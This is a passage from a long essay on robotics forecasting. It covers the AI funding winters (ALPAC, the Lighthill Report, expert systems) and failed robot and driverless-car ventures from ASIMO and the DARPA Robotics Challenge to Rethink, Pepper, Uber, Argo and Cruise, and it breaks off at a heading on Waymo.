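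The hype cycle is therefore a fair warning that enthusiasm can run ahead of a product, but it is almost useless for timing. An investor who sold in 2024 because humanoids were on the chart would have missed Figure's fifteenfold rise, and one who holds through a collapse because the chart shows a recovery next could lose everything.

### Would faster AI research bring robots sooner?

The best argument that robotics will advance faster than it has in the past is the recent progress of AI. In 2026 AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics and does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. If AI can do in months what took researchers decades, Brooks's estimate of 10 to 20 years for a new idea may no longer apply, and the past record of robotics is a poor guide to its future.

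The argument is strongest for the software that controls robots. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) reports early evidence that models with broad prior training now beat models trained from scratch for one manipulation task. Language models passed the same point in the last decade, and improved quickly afterwards. Better methods could also get more out of each hour of data. Other obstacles would shrink less:

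| Obstacle | How better AI could help | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Control software | Better training methods and model designs | Trials on real robots |
| Training data | More learning from each hour; better simulation | Recording force and touch |
| Hands | Faster search for good designs | Finding out how they wear |
| Safety | Better detection of people and falls | Building up an injury record; certification |
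| Production | Better factory planning and gear-making | Six to nine months to build a fast Chinese factory, often two years or more in the West |

A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *R* be the years of work that AI can speed up, *k* the speedup, and *P* the years of physical testing, construction and approval. The total time is

*T* = *R*/*k* + *P*

Suppose a useful humanoid is ten years away, six of research and four of physical work. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls to 4.6 years. If AI makes the research a hundred times faster, the total is still about 4.1 years. These inputs are only illustrative, but faster research can't bring the total below the time the physical work takes.

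Companies can shorten some of the physical work by doing it in parallel. A thousand robot hands being tested at once can collect a lot of data in a month, but they won't show a fault that appears only after twenty months of ordinary use unless engineers can speed up the wear without changing how the hands fail.

AI could also make some obstacles irrelevant. Denain and Rivière point out that software has often made up for weak hardware, as when Physical Intelligence's robots did precise tasks with simple grippers. If a smart enough robot can do most warehouse jobs with two fingers, it doesn't matter much that five-fingered hands wear out. This is the most plausible way for faster AI to prove the skeptics wrong, and it could happen within a few years. But it would help cheap wheeled robots as much as humanoids.

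*Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from the Geneva science foundation GESDA, estimates that major breakthroughs in robot hardware are another 15 years away. Given the errors in forecasts about mathematics, the exact number deserves little weight. The formula supports a weaker claim: robots will probably become skilled sooner than the older surveys suggest, but building, testing and selling large numbers of them will take longer.

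### Who profits from the forecast

Both promoters and skeptics of robots have commercial interests. Investment banks may earn fees when robot companies sell shares, and Gartner sells advice about new technologies. Brooks, a skeptic, mentions while criticizing Waymo's remote helpers in the July update that his own company's warehouse robots need none and "just work." His January scorecard also uses these robots as its example of what a workplace robot should be.

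His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong. He has built and sold more robots than almost any of his critics, and people with no stake in an industry often know little about it. A commercial interest matters most when a forecast uses words too vague to check, such as "pathetic" or "useful", because the reader then has to rely on the forecaster's judgment.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which several leaders of humanoid companies called their own field overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, said humanoids were the right idea but the technology wasn't ready. He compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. Apple dropped the Newton in 1998 and introduced the iPhone nine years later.

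## Did failed predictions cause the AI funding collapses of the 1970s and 1980s?

Documents from the time only partly support the usual account, in which AI researchers promised thinking machines, missed their dates and lost their funding. Wikipedia dates the two funding collapses to about 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. Failed predictions badly hurt machine translation and helped end the AI boom of the 1980s. In Britain, though, they gave a funding agency reasons for a decision it was already inclined to make. In the United States in the 1970s, they probably mattered less than the politics of the Vietnam War.

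### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On January 7, 1954, an IBM computer in New York translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English while scientists and government officials watched. The program had a 250-word vocabulary and six rules. IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) explains how one of the rules worked. The Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so the linguists gave the first word the tag 21 and the second the tag 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

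Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the 1954 Georgetown-IBM translation experiment, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well translate important kinds of text in several languages. He thought scientific and technical writing might need as many as a hundred rules. The demonstration was small, but it led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon, according to Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*.

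The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for about a decade of research. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences form a committee to advise them, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. In ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect." It had several kinds of evidence:

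- When Georgetown's project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output. This took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.
- People who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.
- The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words. A government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words, and experts preferred its text.

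The committee also printed output from four recent systems next to some of the sentences from 1954, which were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison unfair, because the 1954 program only had to handle sentences its designers had chosen, while the later systems worked on unprepared text. But the comparison does show how little the 1954 demonstration had revealed about translating unprepared text.

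Besides citing missed predictions, the committee found no shortage of human translators, since about 500 were looking for government work and there were no vacancies. It wrote that it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need. Hutchins faults it for considering only the American government's need for Russian texts and ignoring business. The committee also overlooked some satisfied users. Nelson (1967), in a news report for Science, found 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who regularly used uncorrected machine translations because they arrived much sooner than human ones.

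The committee estimated that the government spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years, but that total also included computer equipment, conferences and loosely related linguistics. Spending on American machine translation research was probably $12 million to $13 million. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s.

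Some sponsors had lost patience before the report came out. Nelson wrote that they had been reducing funds for four or five years, but the accounts in ALPAC's appendix only partly support this. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then spent more than $2 million in 1964. Georgetown's project received nothing after 1963. The NSF's grants, however, more than doubled between 1961 and 1964, to about $1.5 million. The report seems to have turned these uneven cuts into general ones.

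It also hurt research that the committee wanted to protect. ALPAC recommended more support for computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, and thought $2.5 million to $3 million a year was reasonable. Officials were so worried about readers missing this that they put a letter about it at the front of the report. Walker, a former president of the field's professional society, recalled in *A Society in Transition* (1982) that the argument seemed to "frighten rather than challenge" the funding agencies over the next few years.

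R. Ross Macdonald, the director of Georgetown's project, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had soured many people on machine translation. He then predicted that the technology would be freely usable in four to five years.

### Why Lighthill singled out robots

Edinburgh had Britain's most important center for AI research. Donald Michie had started it in 1963 and wanted to build intelligent robots. By the early 1970s, the center was pressing its main sponsor, the Science Research Council, for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the whole field as an outsider. Lighthill billed the council for 39 days of work, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a study based partly on Lighthill's papers.

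The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) sorts AI into three categories. Category A is advanced automation, such as machines that read printed letters. Category C is the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B is the "bridge" between them, which Lighthill also called "Building Robots". It included programs that played games or moved imaginary blocks, as well as physical machines.

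Lighthill thought that A and C had achieved less than people had hoped but had clear purposes of their own. He thought building robots did not, because the robots imitated human abilities without doing useful work. In his view, it could be justified only by its contribution to A and C, which he considered small. Researchers had found even simple hand-eye coordination extremely difficult, and Lighthill compared the level they were aiming for to what an octopus can learn.

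His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans, and each extra step multiplies that number by ten, so a faster computer can plan only a few steps further ahead. Programs worked well only when people gave them a lot of detailed knowledge about the task, which undermined the hope of building a general-purpose machine.

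Lighthill acknowledged that it might be fairer to judge robot research by its results than by early hopes. But in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000, so he thought it reasonable to check how earlier predictions had turned out.

In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill faced Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy also objected in a published reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy), that most AI researchers would not recognize their work in Lighthill's three categories. The objection is serious because the case against robots depends on the claim that they belong to a separate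 category with no aims of its own. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and elsewhere sent the council letters of protest.

The council had other reasons to act. Howe, who later led the Edinburgh department, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that its founders were feuding and that the council invited Lighthill in because it had heard about this. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes Lighthill as having received a strong steer about what the council expected him to find. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the review's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. This fits a 1982 letter, quoted by Agar, in which Lighthill defended the report by saying it had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Without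 the failed predictions, Lighthill would have had a weaker case, but the council might well have acted against the laboratory anyway.

### What happened to Freddy

Michie's group had a working robot when the report came out. Freddy II had two cameras and two flat gripping plates, and it could build simple toys from a heap of parts. Assembling a toy car and a boat took about 16 hours, according to National Museums Scotland. Freddy once put scattered pieces into a box as instructed, then tried to tidy away the box as well. The team had wanted it to do a few tasks much as a five-year-old would, and found that they had underestimated what a five-year-old can do.

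Freddy remained in service after the report, until 1980, and is now in a museum. In 1974 the university moved Michie's work into a separate unit, and its main AI department turned mostly to reasoning, learning and children's education. The decade was hard on the department, which had only four academics by 1979 (Williams, 2024).

The department was influential despite having only four academic staff. It developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced a large Japanese computing project in the 1980s. Fear of that project helped persuade Western governments to fund AI again. Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983, and Howe writes that the department's academic staff soon grew from 4 to 15, including a group that worked on robots.

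### Was there an American winter in the 1970s?

American researchers had made even bolder predictions. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organizations. He expected more people to work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (mahouts drive elephants) and fewer as scientists and executives. He was right that AI might master office work before manual work, but his date was decades too early. Marvin Minsky of MIT reportedly told Life magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

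Much of the AI funding came from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or specific promises of results. During the Vietnam War, many members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to research with a direct military purpose. It first applied to the 1970 budget, and Haigh dates the explicit restriction on ARPA to 1973. The agency, renamed DARPA, began asking researchers for military justifications and attaching more conditions to its grants.

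This law applied to physics and chemistry as much as to AI, so failed predictions about AI can't explain why it was passed. But they may explain why it hurt AI. Twenty years of research had produced few products that companies wanted to buy, so AI laboratories had few other potential sponsors.

Robotics research also lost funding. Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, the first mobile robot to use AI to navigate without direct human instructions. It moved at about two meters an hour. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, mentions that ARPA's funding for the institute's robot project ran out. One of its leading researchers, Peter Hart, moved on to software that could find mineral deposits.

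But Haigh doubts that the field as a whole had a winter in the 1970s. As evidence, he uses the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society:

| Year | SIGART members | Growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | About 620 | – |
| 1973 | 1,241 | 19% |
| 1978 | 3,500 | 23% |

The group grew slightly faster after 1973 than before, and by 1978 one in eleven members of the society belonged to it. A summary of an interview with Haigh by the podcast network TWiT describes a funding "frost" at a few elite laboratories while the rest of the field grew. The people affected were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, which could explain why later histories gave the frost so much attention.

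Membership figures are weak evidence about funding, since joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. They show that interest in AI kept growing, but not how much research funding fell. The word "winter" better describes what happened in Britain, where Edinburgh's department shrank to four academics.

### The boom and bust of the 1980s

AI recovered by promising more specialized machines. An expert system, for example, is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, such as diagnosing blood infections. A "knowledge engineer" interviews specialists, turns their answers into if-then rules and tests the rules on known cases. When the program gets a case wrong, the engineer traces the rules that led to the mistake and asks the specialists how to fix them.

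The best-known success was XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Hart recalled that a new company seemed to form every week. Two companies from MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI.

Governments joined in because of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and aimed to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, often called the father of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for a national plan comparable to the space shuttle program. He also cofounded three companies in the field.

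DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The agency sold it to Congress by promising direct military uses, including a vehicle that could drive itself. The restrictions of the 1970s had probably made such promises necessary. These promises made failure easier to see, because anyone can tell whether a vehicle drives itself.

In 1984, at AI's main American conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott (no relation to XCON's designer, John McDermott, in any of these accounts) described a worst case for the next five years. He mentioned that some people called it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Much of it came true, but not all:

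| McDermott's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its money to high-performance computing |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing | The project ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals, after more than $400 million; the government kept funding computing research |
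| Every start-up fails and large companies lose interest | The market for expert-system software collapsed, but some companies survived |
| A backlash makes it impossible to get money for anything connected with AI | Too strong: work on speech recognition went well, and AI funding in South Korea rose |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

Haigh doubts there was an AI winter in the 1970s but accepts this one and thinks it lasted two decades. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books had fallen by more than two thirds from their peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010.

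Even in the 1980s, failed predictions were only one cause of the collapse. Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed to the scaling back of Strategic Computing. Ordinary computers became able to run Lisp well enough for much less money, so the companies that sold Lisp workstations would have lost customers even if every expert system had worked as promised.

The main problem with expert systems was the cost of maintaining them. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its own. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total was about $9 million, still far less than the $40 million the systems saved. But few companies were as large as DEC, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Smaller customers found that they had to hire specialists to maintain systems meant to replace experts.

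### How disappointment became a funding cut

Missed predictions did lasting damage to a field only when its products still weren't useful years later. Researchers in computer graphics and databases also made overly optimistic predictions in the 1960s, but nobody talks about a database winter, because their results eventually caught up. In the 1980s, companies selling relational databases, which store information in linked tables, looked much like companies selling expert systems. Both started with bold academic ideas and impressive prototypes. But ordinary companies could use the databases, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

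The damage was also worse where a few sponsors paid for almost everything. Three American agencies funded machine translation, and they jointly asked for the review that discredited it. The Science Research Council was the main sponsor at Edinburgh, and it chose Lighthill as the reviewer. If dozens of independent customers had been paying for the work, some would probably have ignored a bad review, as the scientists at Oak Ridge did.

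A single report could be so powerful because officials couldn't easily judge the research themselves. Only one chapter and a few appendices of the American report dealt directly with machine translation, and Lighthill had no previous background in AI. Promises with deadlines made the reviewers' job easier, because checking a deadline doesn't take the expertise needed to decide whether a theory of grammar is promising. Anyone could see in 1966 that Dostert's five years had long passed.

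The damage spread because different areas of research shared the name "AI". Lighthill supported automation and brain research, yet the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI as a whole. Haigh, drawing on Agar's work, argues that researchers were partly to blame because they had used the broad label to present narrow achievements as steps toward general intelligence. This helped them raise money, but it also meant that a failure in one area could count against all the others.

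In machine translation, some sponsors cut their spending before the damning report and the bad publicity. This differs from the chain reaction that Minsky and another veteran, Roger Schank, feared in 1984, in which pessimism starts among researchers, spreads to the press and then leads to funding cuts.

### How researchers adapted

The easiest defense was to change the name. In the 1980s, companies often sold "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to AI, and British researchers spoke of "knowledge-based systems". The Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics had also dropped "Machine Translation" from its title in 1968, two years after the damning report, but the main reason was a belief that the field had to solve more basic problems first. Walker recalls that members had first voted for the change in 1963, before the committee existed.

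Researchers also found new sources of income. The translation project at Texas lost its funding in 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Howe's department at Edinburgh began teaching undergraduates in 1974, which tied it more closely to the rest of the university. In 1983 Howe founded a nonprofit institute that helped companies apply AI. It broke even from the start, and within a decade its turnover was nearly £1 million a year.

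This renaming makes the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s look deeper than it was, because a count of the phrase "artificial intelligence" leaves out work that continued under other names. The most important example is neural networks, which the leading AI textbooks of the time ignored or dismissed; one from 1983 gave them two sentences. Researchers continued the work as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and in the 2010s it made AI popular again.

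## What happened after earlier robots and driverless cars missed their dates?

Honda also said in June 2018 that it would stop using the ASIMO name but continue developing two-legged robots, according to Meyer (2018), in *Honda’s Trailblazing ASIMO Robot Is Walking Off Into the Sunset*. Other robots fared worse, and so did most of the companies that promised driverless cars for around 2020. These cases can be compared by what the company promised, what failed, who lost money, whether the damage spread to others, and what survived.

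### ASIMO and the robots that never went to Fukushima

Honda's robot research began in 1986 with a sketch of a companion for daily life. ASIMO, unveiled in 2000, could run, climb stairs and pour tea, but Honda never sold it to households. It gave more than 15,000 demonstrations at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, before the demonstrations ended in March 2022, according to the museum's *About the End of Demonstrations by Humanoid Robot ASIMO* (2022).

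In Honda's *P2, the origin of ASIMO, recognized globally as a milestone* (2026), Takahide Yoshiike, who worked mainly on ASIMO's legs, says the robot could catch itself after bumping into someone, but Honda could not guarantee that it would never fall, perhaps onto a small child. In the interview, first published in 2022, he expected robots that move freely among people to take another 10 to 20 years, or longer, which means 2032 at the earliest. Honda now works on legs and hands separately, and is developing a multi-fingered hand for a remote-controlled robot. The company had paid for ASIMO itself, so no start-up investors lost money.

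The Japanese public noticed ASIMO's limits much earlier. After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, many people asked ASIMO's Twitter account why it wasn't helping, The Japan Times (2012) reported. The first robot to enter a reactor building, on April 17, was an American PackBot made by iRobot, the Roomba maker that Brooks had cofounded. Three days later the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun ran the headline "Useless Japanese Robots", according to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Affective Technology in Times of Crisis* (2021).

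Some critics blamed humanoids. Hot Air's *Europe has robots for nuclear crises. Why doesn't Japan?* (2011) reprinted a complaint by Shigeo Hirose of the Tokyo Institute of Technology that most robot experts were concentrating on humanoids and home use. Fortune (2013) estimated that Japan had spent billions of dollars on research aimed largely at humanoid household helpers, which some people derided as toys.

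But Japan had also built robots for this kind of accident and then abandoned them. According to *Japan's Decline as a Robotics Superpower* (Sakai, 2011), the government spent ¥3 billion on six robots after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999. The robots could do jobs such as opening valves and cutting pipes, but a panel that included power companies rejected them, partly because sending people was quicker and easier. Mitsubishi took its robots apart. A science museum disabled Hitachi's for safety and put it in the children's corner. A French robot sat unused at a Japanese university, while another of the same design was still working for a nuclear emergency company in Germany.

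The German company had about thirty trained operators, and the American military had bought more than 3,500 PackBots and similar machines. Japan had no comparable customer to maintain the robots and train people to use them, so the money spent on humanoids was at most part of the problem.

The criticism did not end humanoid research either. The American agency DARPA responded to Fukushima with a contest whose entries included many humanoids. In 2026 the Japanese government was promoting human-shaped heavy machinery, whose inventor had the idea after seeing images of the 2011 disaster (Government of Japan, 2026).

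### Falls at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA wanted robots that could go into a wrecked plant in place of people. In the first round of its Robotics Challenge, in December 2013, the robots had outside power and constant contact with their operators. Schaft, a Japanese start-up that Google had just bought, won with 27 of 32 points, seven more than the next team, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

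The finals in June 2015 were much harder. Each of the 23 teams had an hour for eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs, and the robots had to carry their own power. DARPA deliberately degraded the link between robot and operator to encourage the robots to do more for themselves, as Krotkov and colleagues (2018) explain in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. Three teams completed every task. Pellerin (2015), in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, lists the prizes, and Asia Research News the times:

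| Team | Time | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST, South Korea | 44 min 28 s | $2 million |
| IHMC Robotics, Florida | 50 min 26 s | $1 million |
| Tartan Rescue, Pittsburgh | 55 min 15 s | $500,000 |

The winning humanoid had wheels on its knees so it could kneel and roll on flat floors, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency’s challenge*. Robots had improved a lot in eighteen months. Robohub reported that ten of the 23 teams earned more than half the points, compared with three of 16 in the easier first round.

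Most people saw only the robots' falls at the DARPA Robotics Challenge. IEEE Spectrum magazine's video of the robots collapsing got 1.4 million views in a month. Popular Science published an article titled *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. Japanese reporters wrote that their country's teams had been "badly beaten", and one Japanese robot fell on its back when its knees broke (Nakajima and Funakoshi, 2015, *Japanese robots aren’t much help in disasters*).

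*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own explanations. Serious operator errors caused each of the top six teams to lose time, fail a task or have its robot fall. Small differences also caused trouble. KAIST had practiced with a slightly shorter drill bit, and another robot fell after the estimated height of the ground was off by four centimeters. No two-legged robot that fell got up again. None of the robots used the stair railings, which would have made the climb easier, because each new point of contact makes the calculations harder.

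Atkeson's own team used an Atlas robot that never fell, but its parts failed every few hours or, at best, every few days. The paper concluded that "there is something wrong with robotics", since researchers had made many convincing videos but most robots did badly when somebody else controlled the test.

No investor lost a large sum on the contest, and many of the people and companies involved did well. Jerry Pratt of the second-placed team, who predicted that it would bring the decade of the humanoid forward by perhaps ten years, became Figure's chief technology officer in 2022. Samsung later became the largest shareholder in Rainbow Robotics, the KAIST spin-off that had built the winner's hardware. DARPA ended the program after the finals, though Atkeson and colleagues had expected further contests to bring dramatic improvements, as had happened in DARPA's races for driverless cars. No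 car completed even a tenth of the course in the first race, in 2004, but five finished the next one a year later.

### Baxter and Sawyer

Rethink Robotics, which Brooks cofounded in 2008, promised small manufacturers a robot that anyone could teach and that could work safely beside people. It made the two-armed Baxter and the one-armed Sawyer. Brooks counts both as humanoids and says Rethink sold thousands of them.

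ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* traces the company's failure largely to a spring in each joint. The spring softened collisions with people, and the robot measured its stretch to calculate how hard it was pushing. It also allowed cheaper motors and gears, so a Sawyer cost about $26,000 with accessories, compared with about $50,000 for a robot from the Danish rival Universal Robots. But the springs made the arms less precise. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters to load its machines and found that their arms missed the intended positions. Rethink couldn't fix this without designing a new robot.

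Rethink also misjudged what customers wanted. It had spent heavily on making its robots quick to retrain, but manufacturers rarely rearranged their production lines, according to Paul Maeder, an investor who sat on its board. Brooks had warned engineers in 2012 that nobody knew whether buyers would care about this flexibility. Makers of humanoids are now betting that buyers will. Manufacturers that change products often, as some Chinese firms do, may be more interested, but Rethink's experience is a reason to ask for evidence of demand.

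Rethink Robotics raised $150 million from investors such as Goldman Sachs. A Chinese company planned to buy it but backed out because it feared an American national-security review. In October 2018 Rethink closed and laid off 91 employees, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Rethink Robotics closes its doors* (2018). The German HAHN Group bought its intellectual property.

After Rethink failed, customers still wanted robots that could work beside people, but they preferred Universal's. Universal's sales rose by about half that year, to nearly $250 million, and it hired more than 20 of Rethink's former employees.

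### Pepper, Jibo and Anki

In June 2014 the Japanese telecommunications group SoftBank announced Pepper, a chest-high humanoid on wheels that it called the first personal robot able to read emotions. The company priced Pepper at ¥198,000 and promised to start sales in February 2015 (SoftBank, 2014). Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, hoped robots would enter homes as computers had.

Pepper's advertised price left out a monthly fee of ¥14,800. With the fee, a household would pay about ¥731,000 over three years, nearly four times the advertised amount. Pepper could hold a simple conversation, sing and wave its arms, but an analyst said an iPad could do nearly everything it did (Nussey, 2021, *SoftBank's robotics ambitions short circuit as Pepper loses power*). Its emotion software also made it switch between moods too quickly and unnaturally, according to Fortune (2021).

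SoftBank turned to business customers and put many Peppers in its own phone shops, which helped the sales figures. The company made 27,000 Peppers in all and stopped production in 2020. It then planned to cut about half of the 330 jobs in France, where its subsidiary Aldebaran had developed the robot (Nussey, *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*). People had often asked whether Pepper could vacuum, and SoftBank's next robot, Whiz, mainly vacuumed. After a slow start, Whiz drew orders for 8,000 units in one quarter of 2021.

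A German group then bought Aldebaran. Hadrien Clouet, a member of the French parliament, told the economy minister in March 2025 that the new owner had treated Aldebaran merely as a cost and wanted quick profits (Clouet, *Liquidation de l'entreprise Aldebaran*). This approach may have hastened the company's failure, but Aldebaran had already halved its workforce in 2021 because of low demand for Pepper. It went into liquidation in June 2025, and 106 people lost their jobs. The Chinese company Maxvision bought its equipment and materials at auction for €900,000, according to Eurofound's *Aldebaran, Bankruptcy in France* (2025). Maxvision's French subsidiary, Maxtronics, continues to develop and sell Nao, Aldebaran's smaller humanoid, which many universities use.

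Jibo was a tabletop home robot with a round screen for a face, made by a company founded by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. The company raised more than $3 million from the public in 2014 and promised delivery by the end of 2015, but did not ship the robot until late 2017. By then Amazon and Google were selling smart speakers for a fraction of Jibo's $899 price. The company sold its assets in 2018, and in 2019 Jibo robots played a message telling their owners that the servers they relied on would soon shut down.

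Anki, by contrast, delivered its toy robots and sold well over a million products, but it closed in April 2019 when a round of financing fell through. Both companies' robots depended on online services that somebody had to keep paying for. Buyers of a household humanoid would face the same risk of losing those services, with a much more expensive machine.

A company can fail even when its home robot sells well. Brooks says that iRobot put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Chinese rivals had undercut it, and Amazon had abandoned a plan to buy it when European regulators objected. Robot vacuum cleaners remain common.

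### What Google did with its robot companies

In 2013 Google bought eight robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics and Schaft. Andy Rubin, who had created the Android phone software, led the project but left the next year. Google withdrew Schaft from DARPA's finals, and in 2017 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to sell Boston Dynamics and Schaft to SoftBank. The Schaft sale fell through, and Alphabet closed Schaft in 2018. SoftBank later sold most of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai at a valuation of $1.1 billion.

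The robot maker that won DARPA's first round shut down within five years. Boston Dynamics changed owners three times in less than a decade and also had no large commercial market for most of that time. It survived because each owner found a buyer willing to keep paying for research, and it now trains Atlas for Hyundai's factories.

### Driverless cars by 2020

Driverless cars attracted far more money than any of these robots, and their promoters gave firmer dates:

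| Who | Said in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | A ride service using cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Missed; Ford gave up in 2022 |
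| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Missed; Lyft sold its driverless unit in 2021 |
| Musk | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2017 | Highly automated cars with Audi on the road by 2020 | Missed |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in 2019 | Missed; paid driverless rides began in 2022 |

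Two of these forecasters, Musk and Huang, now make predictions about humanoids. Their record with driverless cars is a reason to doubt their dates for humanoids, but Waymo's later growth shows that such a record is a poor guide to whether the technology will arrive at all.

### Uber, Argo and Cruise

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would step into the car's path. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone. The investigators also criticized Uber's weak safety culture.

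Uber stopped its tests for nine months, and a few other companies paused briefly. In December 2020 Uber handed its driverless unit to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The industry as a whole kept going. Less than nine months after Herzberg's death, Waymo, which had grown out of Google's project, launched a paid service in the suburbs of Phoenix, in the state where she had died.

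Argo AI had no comparable accident, but delay and cost were enough to close the company, which had about 2,000 employees. Ford and Volkswagen had put billions of dollars into it, and both decided in October 2022 to stop funding it. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off, and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop the technology itself.

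Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, missed its 2019 date by about three years, but investors still valued it at $30 billion in early 2021. Its crisis began on October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

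Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They played a video, but a poor internet connection made it hard to follow, and they did not mention the dragging to most of the officials. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no proof that the company had set out to deceive, but blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

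The fine was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. A month later GM stopped funding its robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Cruise had lost more than a year of service because of the accident, and Waymo had pulled far ahead in that time. We can't know whether GM would have continued without the accident, since Ford had given up on Argo without one. But the accident and Cruise's handling of it took its cars off the road in about three weeks, which years of delay had not done.

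### Waymo in 2026

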